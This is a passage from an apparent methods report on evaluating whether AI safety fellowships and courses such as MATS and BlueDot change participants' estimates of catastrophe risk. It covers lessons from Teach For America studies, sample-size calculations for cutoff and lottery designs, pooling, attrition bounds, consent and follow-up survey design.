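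These points also differ from Dobbie and Fryer's. Conn and colleagues rescaled each five-point agreement scale to run from 0 to 100, so a person who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds 25 points. Dobbie and Fryer mostly counted the share of people who gave a favourable answer, and where only "strongly agree" qualified, the same move counts as 100. This may explain a good part of the difference in size between the studies' results. Shifts of 8 to 12 points on Conn and colleagues' scale are about a third to a half of one step.

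Conn and colleagues found shifts of about that size on several beliefs. Teaching lowered agreement that poor families value education less than richer ones by about 10 points, and raised agreement that every child in the country could get an excellent education by 11. Mo and Conn found that teaching lowered an index of resentment towards black Americans by 12.6 points. They detected no change in how close people felt to the elderly or to Christians, which teaching was unlikely to affect. Ten of their 26 outcomes remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many.

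Conn and colleagues detected no change in views on several contested policies: teachers' unions, performance pay, the Common Core curriculum standards and funding schools according to need. This doesn't rule out an effect. Support for stronger union bargaining, for example, averaged 51 among participants and an estimated 57 without the programme, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Support for expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, fell by 12 points, and support for private-school vouchers fell by 11. TFA alumni have founded several prominent charter networks, so it seems unlikely that recruits were just repeating the views of the people around them.

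The averages in the online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* allow a rough check on the size of the effects. All figures here use the 0-to-100 scale.

| Belief | Rejected | Declined an offer | Taught | Effect at the cutoff | Effect with bandwidth doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor families value education less | 35.0 | 32.0 | 24.4 | −8.5 | −9.8 |
| Systemic injustice contributes to unequal education | 78.2 | 79.7 | 86.1 | +7.4 | +6.7 |
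| Poor and rich students have equal opportunities | 11.2 | 8.5 | 7.1 | −11.3 | −6.4 |
| Society is to blame for poverty (index) | 62.3 | 62.9 | 65.0 | +9.3 | +5.8 |
| Support for the political system (index) | 47.0 | 48.7 | 47.5 | −10.4 | −5.0 |

In the first row, if teaching lowered agreement by 8.5 points, the people who taught would otherwise have averaged 32.9, which lies between the averages for those who declined an offer and those TFA rejected. The same calculation for the last row gives 57.9, about 9 points above the people who declined and 11 above the rejected. The people who taught may have started with unusually strong faith in the political system, or perhaps only borderline recruits lost so much of it. The estimate may also be too large, since it halves when the bandwidth doubles.

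The first two effects are the best supported of the five and barely change with the wider bandwidth. Both concern why poor children do worse at school, something these recruits saw every working day. All five effects also keep the same direction at half the bandwidth, though with wider margins of error.

### Was it the offer or the teaching?

Mo and Conn and their colleagues checked in several ways whether the offer itself had changed people's beliefs.

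Mo and Conn first repeated the cutoff analysis with admission in place of participation. The effects shrank by 0.2 to 1.8 points, which they took as a sign that participation was responsible. This is weak evidence, because the effects would shrink even if the offer letter had caused the entire difference. Offers jumped by 28.7 percentage points at the cutoff and participation by 24.9, so a difference of 2.5 points between the two sides becomes an effect of 10.0 when divided by the jump in participation and 8.7 when divided by the jump in offers.

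A better check compares only people who received offers. Mo and Conn found that those who taught differed from those who declined on 25 of 26 outcomes, after adjusting for admission score and background. Conn and colleagues found differences on 15 of 19 outcomes. Receiving an offer can't explain these differences, since both groups received one. But people choose whether to decline, and someone who turned down teaching for a job at a bank may already have seen poverty differently. Adjusting for age, grades and religiosity would not remove that prior difference.

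Recruits who had only just started provide more convincing evidence. Mo and Conn surveyed the 2015 cohort between October and December of its first year, when recruits had received an offer and finished their summer training but had taught for less than three months. They detected no effect on any of the 26 outcomes. For 24 of them, the estimate was closer to zero than the estimate for people who had finished the programme, or had the opposite sign. If the offer, the training or a difference in prior beliefs had caused the later effects, those effects should already have been visible in the new recruits. Mo and Conn caution that this group was too small for the result to be conclusive. Dobbie and Fryer reported a similar result in the 2011 version of their paper: recruits still in their two years of teaching were no more racially tolerant than comparable applicants who were not teaching.

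The effects also depended on whom people taught. Among recruits in regions where most TFA students were black, feelings of closeness to black Americans rose by 19.1 points, compared with 1.3 points elsewhere. The corresponding figures for closeness to Hispanic Americans were 14.6 and 2.5. The offer itself does not obviously explain this pattern, but recruits could state which regions they preferred, and some may have asked for places where they already felt at home.

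Teaching is therefore the most likely cause, but Dobbie and Fryer acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effect of TFA from the effect of teaching, and that any new teacher might have changed in the same way. A fellowship study would have a similar difficulty. A fellow who becomes more worried may be responding to the mentor and the seminars, or to spending three months thinking about AI risk, which an applicant who narrowly missed the cutoff could do at home.

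### What a baseline would have added

Nobody asked these applicants about their beliefs before TFA decided whom to admit, so Mo and Conn had to rely on background data and interview marks. They found no jump at the cutoff in any of 13 background characteristics, or in the mark for respecting people with different experiences (p = 0.804). This is reassuring but indirect evidence that applicants on either side of the cutoff began with similar beliefs, since two applicants with the same grades and interview mark can still disagree about why people are poor.

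With a baseline survey, the researchers could have tested for a jump in the beliefs themselves and explained the odd figures on support for the political system. The survey would have shown whether recruits really started at about 58 on that index. If they had started at 48, the 10-point effect could not have applied to recruits in general unless their support would otherwise have risen by about 10 points.

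More importantly for the question about AI safety alumni, the TFA studies measure persuasion but not self-selection or admission selection. They estimate that teaching made borderline applicants more likely to blame society for poverty, but they don't show how strongly alumni already held that view when they applied.

Even with a baseline, a survey can't tell whether people's beliefs changed or only how they report them. Dobbie and Fryer raise this possibility about TFA in the manuscript of their 2015 paper, and they trust the implicit test and the employment data more for that reason. A fellow could similarly learn which catastrophe estimates sound respectable among safety researchers, and there is no implicit test for such estimates.

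### From classrooms to fellowships

TFA recruits teach full-time for two years, far longer than a MATS fellowship or a BlueDot course. TFA's summer training, which lasted five weeks for the cohorts Dobbie and Fryer studied, is closer to the length of a fellowship. The newest recruits in Mo and Conn's study had completed summer training and several weeks of teaching, with no detectable change in their beliefs. If that result is right, the large effects required long experience, and a short programme might have much smaller effects.

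The kind of experience differs too. TFA's recruits met the children whose prospects they were judging, but fellows can't observe an AI catastrophe to revise their estimate of how likely one is. They have to rely on arguments, experiments on present-day systems and the opinions of colleagues. These may change people's beliefs less than teaching does, or they may change them more, because fellows have so little direct experience to check their estimates against.

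The outcomes are also hard to translate into estimates of catastrophe risk, because half a step on an agreement scale has no equivalent in percentage points of probability. Of the questions in these studies, Dobbie and Fryer's open-ended one about the share of minority students who could be expected to finish college is the most similar to a catastrophe estimate. Teaching raised the average answer by 22.4 points, so a programme can change a number that people supply themselves. But about 18% fewer people answered this question than the one on whether poor children can compete, and some fellowship applicants might likewise skip a question that asks for a probability.

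Even with almost 20,000 answers from TFA applicants about the political system, Mo and Conn's estimate of that effect had a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With the same margin, researchers could not distinguish a fellowship that raised catastrophe estimates by 3 points from one that had no effect, and even MATS attracts far fewer applicants than TFA.

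## Small cohorts: sample size, pooling and lotteries

The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect it has to detect and on how the programme gives out places. Researchers normally aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect.

### From 350 people to 1,960

The cheapest design is a lottery that gives half the applicants a place. The number of people it needs is

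N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's later answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, N is about 350. If catastrophe estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an effect of 7.5 points. An even split is the best choice when answers vary equally in both groups, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes it as usually close to the best otherwise.

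A cutoff design needs more people. In a lottery, high and low scorers are equally likely to win. At a cutoff, everyone above the line has a higher admission score than everyone below it, so researchers have to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. This multiplies the number of people by

1 / (1 − c²)

where c is the correlation between admission scores and being above the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, c² is 0.637 and the multiplier is 2.75. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, traces this figure to work by Goldberger in 1972.

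A participation jump of only 0.5 halves the difference between the two sides, so detecting it takes four times as many people. Adjusting for a baseline measure that correlates at 0.7 with later answers reduces the required sample to 51% of its original size.

| Design | Multiply by | People needed to detect 7.5 points | People needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery, everyone complies | | 350 | 2,180 |
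| Cutoff instead of lottery | 2.75 | 960 | 6,000 |
| Participation jump of 0.5 | 4 | 3,840 | 24,000 |
| Baseline correlated at 0.7 | 0.51 | 1,960 | 12,200 |

These figures count people who answer the follow-up survey, so a study needs more applicants than this. The reduction in sample size from using a baseline is realistic. In Schochet's calculations for one type of school study, a baseline that explained half the variation in results cut the number of schools needed from 131 to 66.

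The multiplier of 2.75 is too low for most fellowships, because ranks are evenly spread instead of following a bell curve. A guide from the research organisation MDRC shows that an even spread raises the multiplier to 4. A programme that admits few applicants also needs more people than the table suggests. Schochet gives a multiplier of only 1.52 when 10% of applicants are above the cutoff, but this is relative to a lottery that also admits 10%, which needs about 970 people instead of 350. The cutoff design therefore needs about 1,470 people where the table has 960, and about 3,000 where it has 1,960.

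The bandwidth increases the required sample the most. The multiplier of 2.75 applies only if researchers use every applicant and a straight line fits all of them. In practice, they discard people far from the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four education studies and found that a cutoff design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly for this reason. Those multipliers raise the required sample from 1,960 to between 6,400 and 12,100. In a worked example in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, David McKenzie uses a multiplier of 9 and a participation jump of 0.6, and finds that a cutoff study needs 6,568 people to be as informative as a randomised trial of 264.

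### One fellowship cohort or one large course

MATS's summer 2026 cohort had about 2,200 applicants, far fewer than the roughly 60,000 required. A sample of 1,960 would be enough if the jump at the composite gate were 0.5, but the jump was only about 0.09.

The mentors' ranked lists have a much larger jump but far fewer people. In *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Swartzentruber and Kaizar (2022) argue that the total number of people is a poor measure of a cutoff study's size, and propose one that also accounts for how densely people cluster around the cutoff. The roughly 2,000 applicants whom no mentor ranked add almost nothing to a comparison at the bottom of the mentors' lists.

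For a cohort whose size is already fixed, researchers can turn the calculation round and ask for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose all 189 ranked applicants answer, two thirds of them are above the cutoff, their positions are evenly spread, and participation jumps by 0.8. Schochet's multiplier for this case is 2.97, so the standard error is

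25 × √(2.97 / (189 × ⅔ × ⅓)) × √0.51 / 0.8 = 5.9 points

and the minimum detectable effect is about 17 points. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 31 cohorts of this size.

A significant result from a study this small could also mislead. With a standard error of 5.9 points, an estimate has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 3 points, any significant positive estimate would be at least about four times the true effect. Researchers in other fields still run underpowered cutoff studies. Of 64 analyses in political science, only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, according to *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021).

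A large course has a better chance of detecting an effect. BlueDot has had at least 10,000 alumni since 2022, so if it has always turned down more than half of its applicants, it has averaged more than 4,000 applications a year. If it had a clean admissions cutoff, one year's applicants could be enough to detect a 7.5-point effect under textbook conditions, and about three years' applicants could be enough for a 3-point effect, provided nearly everyone answered the survey.

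Researchers who already have everyone's admission scores should spend most of their survey budget on people near the cutoff. The free package rdpower, updated in May 2026, calculates power, sample size and minimum detectable effects for cutoff designs. Its manual is *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026).

### Pooling programmes and years

Small programmes can pool their applicants. Combining four equally informative cohorts halves the margin of error compared with using one. The programmes all have to ask the same question at the same stage of admissions and follow people up after the same interval, so they need to agree on these before the first cohort applies.

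Researchers first subtract each cohort's cutoff from its admission scores, so that zero represents the cutoff in every cohort. The size of a mark can still differ between programmes, since MATS's composite runs from 0 to 4 and another programme might mark out of 100. Dividing the results by the standard deviation of each cohort's scores puts them on a similar scale. If the standard deviation is 0.5 at the first programme and 10 at the second, an applicant 0.25 above the first cutoff and one 5 above the second are both half a standard deviation above their cutoffs.

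The cohorts should stay separate in the model:

Y = a_c + J × A + b_c × x + d_c × A × x + g × B

This is the earlier equation with a subscript c for the cohort. Each cohort has its own starting level and slopes, and the cohorts share only the jump J and the baseline's coefficient g. If frightening news raises everyone's estimates in 2027, the starting level for that year's cohort absorbs the rise.

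A single J is harder to defend when programmes have different effects. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds* (2021) calls it unreasonable to expect the same effect at every cutoff when the treatments also differ, as a 25-hour course and a ten-week fellowship do. Suppose a course raises estimates by 1 point and has 2,000 people near its cutoff, while a fellowship raises them by 8 points and has 200. Weighted by the number of people, the pooled effect is 1.6 points, which is close to the course's effect but far below the fellowship's. If one programme alarmed people and another reassured them, the pooled effect could be zero even though both had changed people's beliefs.

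Researchers can therefore report an estimate for each cutoff beside the pooled one, and *Analysis of Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs or Multiple Scores* (2019) describes software that produces both. But each separate estimate relies on the small sample that pooling was meant to enlarge, and the difference between two equally precise estimates is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret because, as *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* points out, people at different cutoffs come from different populations. A larger effect at one fellowship might reflect its teaching or the kind of person who applies there.

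Pooling several rounds of the same programme is safer than pooling different programmes, as long as the programme hasn't changed much. But combining records from different programmes would also let researchers see how often applicants rejected by one attend another. For example, someone MATS rejects may attend ARENA a few months later.

### When a study finds no effect

Suppose a pooled study estimates that a fellowship raised catastrophe estimates by 2 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 7, so the result is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the fellowship has no effect on beliefs, because the data are consistent with an effect of 5 points as well as with zero.

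Readers can judge such a result better if researchers report the minimum detectable effect, here about 7 points. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends this over calculating the study's power afterwards from the estimated effect, because such calculations are often unreliable.

To claim that the effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points in either direction, and check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In this study it runs from about −2 to 6, so the test is inconclusive. With an estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 1.2, it would run from −1.5 to 2.5, and the researchers could reasonably conclude that any effect was smaller than 3 points. An equivalence test needs a large sample.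 Even if the true effect were zero, an 80% chance of passing would require about 9% more people than an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

A Bayesian estimate is useful at any sample size because it gives probabilities for effects of different sizes, which a funder can use. It combines the data with a prior, which describes what effects seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. After the study with the 2-point estimate, the probability that the fellowship raised estimates is 76%, and the probability that it raised them by more than 3 points is 27%. With a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the probability of an increase of more than 3 points falls to 8%. Researchers should publish results for several priors. If the conclusions change this much between them, the study has too little data to settle the question.

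### Lotteries and delayed starts

A programme can make its effect easier to measure by admitting some applicants by lottery. It might admit everyone who scores above 75, reject everyone below 65, and draw lots for the rest. Comparing lottery winners with losers doesn't require fitting lines on either side of a cutoff or choosing a bandwidth. With the same participation difference of 0.5 and the same baseline, detecting a 7.5-point effect takes about 710 people, compared with 1,960 for the cutoff design. If the difference is 0.8, which is plausible when few losers get in by another route, it takes about 280. The result also applies to everyone in the lottery band, not only to people at a single score.

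A lottery can give applicants different chances of admission. A programme that trusts its scores could give applicants who score 74 an 80% chance and those who score 66 a 20% chance. Because the researchers know each person's chance, they can correct for it by giving more weight to people whose lottery result was unlikely. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) works out such lotteries for social programmes that want to favour the neediest people, and compares the sample sizes they need with those for an even lottery and a cutoff. The same mathematics works for a fellowship that wants to favour the strongest applicants, but the study needs more people as the lottery favours them more heavily.

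Courses can instead randomise the start date, so that nobody loses a place. An organisation like BlueDot could accept 1,600 people, start half of them in September and the other half in January, and survey everyone in December. Because both groups were accepted, the prestige of being chosen can't explain a difference between them. If 85% of the first group take the course and nobody in the second group takes it early, about 1,540 responses would be enough to detect a 3-point effect.

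The comparison ends when the second group starts, so a delayed start can't show whether a change in belief lasts a year. People waiting for January may also read ahead, which would make the course look less influential than it is. Even so, this is probably the best design available for a course that runs several times a year, and it doesn't require admission scores.

A programme with 30 places that prefers not to randomise can compare its participants with 30 applicants it narrowly rejected, adjusting for baseline estimates. If everyone answers, the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error, but not any bias from differences between the groups that the baseline estimates don't capture.

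### The dispute over randomising MATS places

The audit of 17 programmes set off a public argument about whether MATS should try a lottery. One critic, drawing on experience in global health, proposed randomising entry among the best applicants for a single round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose the fellows themselves, and that the best mentors will work only with the strongest applicants. MATS cannot make them take anyone else. He also expects AGI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts and that slightly weaker fellows would waste scarce mentoring time. He argued too that results would come too late to be much use, because the outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading research roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship.

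Another participant replied that if a programme has many good applicants, their ranking is mostly noise, so a lottery among them would hardly worsen selection. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* provides some evidence for this. It includes an anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people whom they had met before 2021. On a ten-point scale, the average difference between the first and later ratings was 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". However, the researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, knowing how the people had turned out, and had based them on meetings instead of applications.

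MATS's own records are consistent with this. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and the author describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". A coding test that predicted admission in those cohorts had almost no relationship with the ratings. These analyses are a poor test of the whole admissions process because they cover only people who got in, and any predictor looks weaker in a group that has already been selected. This limitation matters less for a lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff, who are also similar to one another.

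The order is only partly noise, though. Among empirical applicants at mentor review, if you pick one person at random whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked person has the higher composite 68% of the time. And a mentor who can't predict who will do good research could still consistently prefer applicants who are worried about AI.

A small lottery would meet most of Kidd's objections. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to have in their last place, and MATS could toss a coin to choose between them. No mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow, and the cohort would be no weaker in the mentors' judgement. Forty mentors would provide 80 applicants. If participation rates differed by 0.8 between lottery winners and losers, and both groups completed a baseline survey, the minimum detectable effect would be about 14 points, slightly better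 than the 17 points from a cutoff study of all 189 ranked applicants. Pooling ten such cohorts would reduce it to between 4 and 5 points. The delay is also less of a problem for beliefs than for careers, because researchers can ask both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is as soon as the fellowship ends.

An ML4Good evaluator objected that a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff never includes the bootcamp's best three participants. The bootcamp runs mainly for those three, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. This is a serious limitation for a study of careers, but it may matter less for a study of beliefs, since there is no obvious reason why the most talented fellows should change their minds the most.

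The audit argued that Kidd's urgency was a reason to do a retrospective study, which would not disturb any cohort. Public profiles and publication records often show which past applicants now work in AI safety, but not what they believed when they applied. Researchers could still ask past applicants for a catastrophe estimate today, as Mo and Conn did with beliefs about poverty, and compare the answers on either side of an old cutoff. Without a baseline, they would need 3,840 people instead of 1,960 and, like the TFA studies, could measure only persuasion. Asking people to recall their old estimates would be a weak substitute, because someone who has become more worried may remember having always been worried.

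## Following up admitted and rejected applicants

No AI safety programme seems to have published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected. An evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, using AI to search what they had published and then checking every figure against the original page. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own opinions.

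The audit covers only what programmes have made public. ML4Good, which was not among the 17 it covered, had written an impact assessment for a funding application before the audit appeared but published it only afterwards. The assessment gives a response rate and tries to allow for alumni who did not reply, but has no comparison group. ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. As of early October 2026, no such follow-up appears to be public.

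Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to the audit by saying that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving has not published these investigations, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them looked at rejected applicants. A critic added that choosing the best available grants differs from working out what would have happened without a programme. Kidd also doubted that independent evaluators would do better, because judging a programme's effect on AI risk takes scarce expertise. That shortage matters less for a survey of beliefs, since the evaluators only have to record what people think.

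### What the existing follow-ups can tell us

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Kidd believes it commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly. The assessors looked for participants whose involvement in AI safety research seemed to increase sharply after the camp. They warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research". Like any study of participants alone, the assessment therefore cannot reliably separate the camp's effect from selection, and it concerns careers rather than beliefs.

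MATS has published results from at least two alumni surveys. The earlier one, from about two years ago, had a 46% response rate. Kidd cites its finding that 78% of respondents thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone who saw only a 20% chance that MATS had made the difference could honestly answer "possibly".

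In the same report, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. If that means 30% of the 46% who replied, it is 14% of all alumni. We don't know how the other 54% would have answered, so the true share could be from 14% to 68%.

The 2025 survey has no published response rate. MATS analyzed the 106 of 123 respondents it could match to recent cohorts, 4 to 20 from each, and counted anyone who left the funding question blank as having received no funding. According to the text of the analysis, alumni credit MATS mostly with connections and a stronger CV, but research and technical skill come first in its table. Neither survey seems to have included a question about the likelihood of catastrophe.

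Programmes also can't count on participants to keep answering surveys. Of the 36 people in the MATS extension phase that ended in July 2024, only 16 completed the survey at the end, most of them based at the London office. Eighteen took part in a follow-up about five months later. Near-miss applicants have less reason to reply than people who spent half a year with MATS.

### When to ask again

Three follow-ups would suit most programmes, one shortly after the programme ends and the others one year and about three years after the admissions decision. Researchers should send each survey to admitted and rejected applicants on the same day. They can't time it from when each person finished, because rejected applicants have no finish date. Each survey should repeat the baseline question for everyone, with the same fixed date of 2100.

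The survey at the end of the program measures beliefs before many near-miss applicants have had time to join something else. But participants have just spent weeks among people who worry about AI, and some may be hoping for an extension. Running the survey a week or two after extension decisions would remove some of the motive to sound concerned.

The one-year survey should provide the main result, because the excitement of the programme will have had time to fade. But extensions for the autumn 2026 MATS cohort could run until the end of 2027, so a survey in September 2027 would reach some fellows who were still receiving MATS funding. Researchers should record which fellows are still funded, and use the three-year survey to see whether any change lasts after people leave.

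Each survey should close within about three weeks. Fellows will probably answer quickly, while rejected applicants may need several reminders, and the news can change in the meantime. If a survey had opened on 1 September 2026, most fellows might have replied before researchers' warnings about AI made national news on 8 September, and most rejected applicants might have replied afterwards. The rejected applicants could then have looked more worried only because they answered later. Recording the date of each reply would help the survey team spot this.

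### Reaching both groups in the same way

Researchers should contact all applicants through the details they gave when they applied, as Mo and Conn did with Teach For America applicants. A programme will usually have newer addresses for its alumni, and may also have them in a chat group, as MATS does, but using these would raise the response rate only among participants. Application forms could also ask for a personal email address, since many applicants are students who will lose their university accounts.

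The survey invitation should come from researchers outside the programme, since rejected applicants may not want to help the programme and fellows may want to please it. People may mistake an email from an unfamiliar sender for spam, but the programme can make this less likely by naming the researchers on the application form and in every decision letter. Both groups should get the same invitation, which should mention the application but not its result.

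Paying applicants to respond would help. During the argument over the audit, one participant suggested giving each rejected applicant $50 to fill in a survey. At that rate, payments to the 189 applicants whom MATS's mentors ranked for summer 2026 would total at most $9,450 per survey, or about $28,000 for three. A study that needed 2,000 replies would have to pay $100,000 per survey, so it might use a prize draw instead, as Dobbie and Fryer did. Researchers should offer admitted and rejected applicants the same payment, but they can send extra reminders to whichever group has the lower response rate.

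### Consent and linked records

The study has to link each person's admission score to their answers. Programmes collected those scores to choose participants, and the audit advises against simply reusing them for research. To use scores from past cohorts, a programme would need either new consent or a documented assessment of its legitimate interests, a basis in European and British data protection law for using personal data without consent. This could make a lot of data available, since MATS has application records for five cohorts.

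New applicants can give permission by ticking a box on the application form. The box should be optional and the answer hidden from reviewers, or people may tick it only to improve their chances. Asking before the decision also protects the comparison, because applicants just above and below the cutoff don't yet know their result and should agree at similar rates. If the programme asked afterwards, rejected applicants might refuse more often, and researchers would have to treat their refusals as another form of non-response.

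To keep answers confidential, one member of the research team can hold the names and send the surveys, while the analysts see only each person's code, score and answers. The programme never receives individual answers.

Results without names can still identify people when groups are small. If a stream has only one near-miss applicant, publishing that stream's averages would show the mentor what that person believes. Researchers should publish pooled results and delete the names after the last survey.

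### When more fellows than rejected applicants reply

Attrition, the loss of respondents between baseline and follow-up, is most damaging when it differs between the groups. Suppose 100 applicants just above the cutoff all take part, and 100 just below it do not. A year later, 80 of the fellows and 50 of the near-miss applicants answer the survey. The average estimate is 27.5% among the fellows who answer and 24.5% among the near-miss applicants who answer, so the programme appears to have raised estimates by 3 percentage points.

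The two averages may describe different kinds of people. Some fellows who answered would probably have ignored the survey if the programme had rejected them, and their counterparts below the cutoff did ignore it. To make the groups comparable, researchers would have to remove these fellows, who make up

(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%

of the fellows who replied, or 30 out of 80. Nobody knows which 30 they are, but researchers can work out the most extreme possibilities by removing the 30 highest answers and then, separately, the 30 lowest. The results are known as Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. With invented answers, the calculation looks like this:

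| Fellow's estimate | Fellows who gave it | Left without the 30 highest | Left without the 30 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 15% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 27.5% | 14% | 39% |

Subtracting the near-miss applicants' 24.5% gives a range from −10.5 to +14.5 points. The programme could have made people much less worried or much more worried, and the apparent effect of 3 points doesn't show which. Including the ordinary margin of error would widen the range further.

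The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike before the decision, and that admission never stops anyone from replying. The second assumption fails if, for example, some people would reply if rejected, because they plan to reapply, but would be too busy to reply if admitted. The range also applies only to people who would reply whether or not they were admitted, who are half of the applicants here. Without the assumption about who replies, each missing answer could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the range would be about −40 to +30 points.

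Similar response rates make the range much narrower. If 76 near-miss applicants had replied and their average had stayed the same, researchers would need to remove only 4 of the 80 fellows, and the range would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.2 points. With 55 replies from each group, they would not need to remove anyone. A study with modest but equal response rates can therefore be more informative than one in which nearly every fellow replies but only half of the rejected applicants do.

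Woodside withheld the final stipend until participants completed the survey. A reason not to copy this method is that it could widen the gap in response rates, since rejected applicants have no stipend to withhold. If it raised the fellows' response rate from 80% to 100% while the near-miss applicants' rate stayed at 50%, researchers would have to remove 50% of the fellows' answers, instead of 37.5%, to equalize the rates.

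Researchers studying a real cutoff should compare response rates just above and just below it, rather than across all applicants, because a large overall gap can almost disappear at the cutoff, as it did at Teach For America. If only some applicants just above the cutoff take part in the program, researchers also have to divide the range of possible effects by the jump in the participation rate at the cutoff. A jump of 0.5 would roughly double the range in the example, to between −21 and +29 points.

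Baseline answers make the problem easier to detect and somewhat smaller. If near-miss applicants averaged 21% at baseline but those who later replied had averaged 26%, the less worried ones dropped out more often. Before trimming the group, researchers can also subtract the part of each later answer that the baseline predicts. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, this would narrow the range in the example from 25 points to about 18.

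### What rejected applicants do next

Rejected applicants may take other courses or apply again during the following year. In a collection of rejection letters from more than 20 AI safety organisations, almost all encourage people to apply again and nearly half mention BlueDot. People seem to follow the advice to reapply, since about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

The table shows how this can change the result, assuming that everyone just above the cutoff takes part, that the programme raises their estimates by 3 points, and that only one thing happens to the 100 people just below the cutoff.

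| Near-miss applicants | Change in their average | Measured difference | Does recording it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 reapply and take part before the follow-up | +0.9 | 2.1 points | Yes |
| 40 take a course that raises estimates by 2 points | +0.8 | 2.2 points | Partly |
| 50 read on their own and rise by 1 point | +0.5 | 2.5 points | Only to describe the comparison |
| 25 are disappointed and give answers 4 points lower | −1.0 | 4.0 points | A little |

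Successful reapplications are the easiest to handle. If researchers count anyone who has taken part by the time of the follow-up, participation at the cutoff jumps by 70 percentage points instead of 100. Dividing 2.1 by 0.7 gives the correct 3 points. This assumes that the programme affects people equally whenever they join, which may be wrong because someone who got in on the second attempt will have finished more recently, and a change in belief might fade with time.

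Other programmes are harder to allow for because their effects may differ from the fellowship's. Using the table's figures, researchers who ignored the courses would get an effect of 2.2 points. Those who counted a course as equal to the fellowship would divide 2.2 by 0.6 and get 3.7. If the course changed beliefs more than the fellowship did, the comparison could even get the direction of the fellowship's effect wrong. Suppose 70 near-miss applicants took a course that raised estimates by 5 points. The near-miss group's average would rise by 3.5 points, and the fellowship would appear to lower estimates by half a point.

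The follow-up should ask which programmes people have joined, when, and how many hours they spent on each. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups and fellowships, is building a database for sharing information, with consent, about programme participants and job applicants. Researchers could use it to check whether people remember their participation correctly.

Some programmes give their strongest rejected applicants extra help, which makes the comparison group even less ordinary. Horizon, which runs policy programmes in Washington, invites the top group of applicants rejected from its career accelerator to an expenses-paid workshop and gives them $400 of credit for application reviews. Lateral Workshop tells its top rejected applicants that they came close, and ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter. Comparing Horizon's participants with those who narrowly missed a place would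 partly compare the accelerator with the workshop. Researchers should record which letter and what help each person received.

Many near-miss applicants would have read about AI safety at home even if they had never heard of the programme. That reading belongs in Y₀, the estimate a participant would have given without taking part. It complicates the comparison only if the rejection prompted more of it, for instance through a reading list in the rejection letter. Researchers can report how much each group read, but they shouldn't limit the comparison to fellows and near-miss applicants who read the same amount, because the fellowship may change beliefs partly by changing how much people read, and this would remove that part of its effect.

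Disappointment is the most troublesome possibility because it can make a programme with no effect appear to have one. Rejected applicants may play down the danger, or lose interest in the field and give a low risk estimate without much thought. This would make the programme appear to raise estimates, or hide the effect of a programme that lowered them. There seems to be no data on how common these reactions are, and rejection could also make some people more pessimistic.

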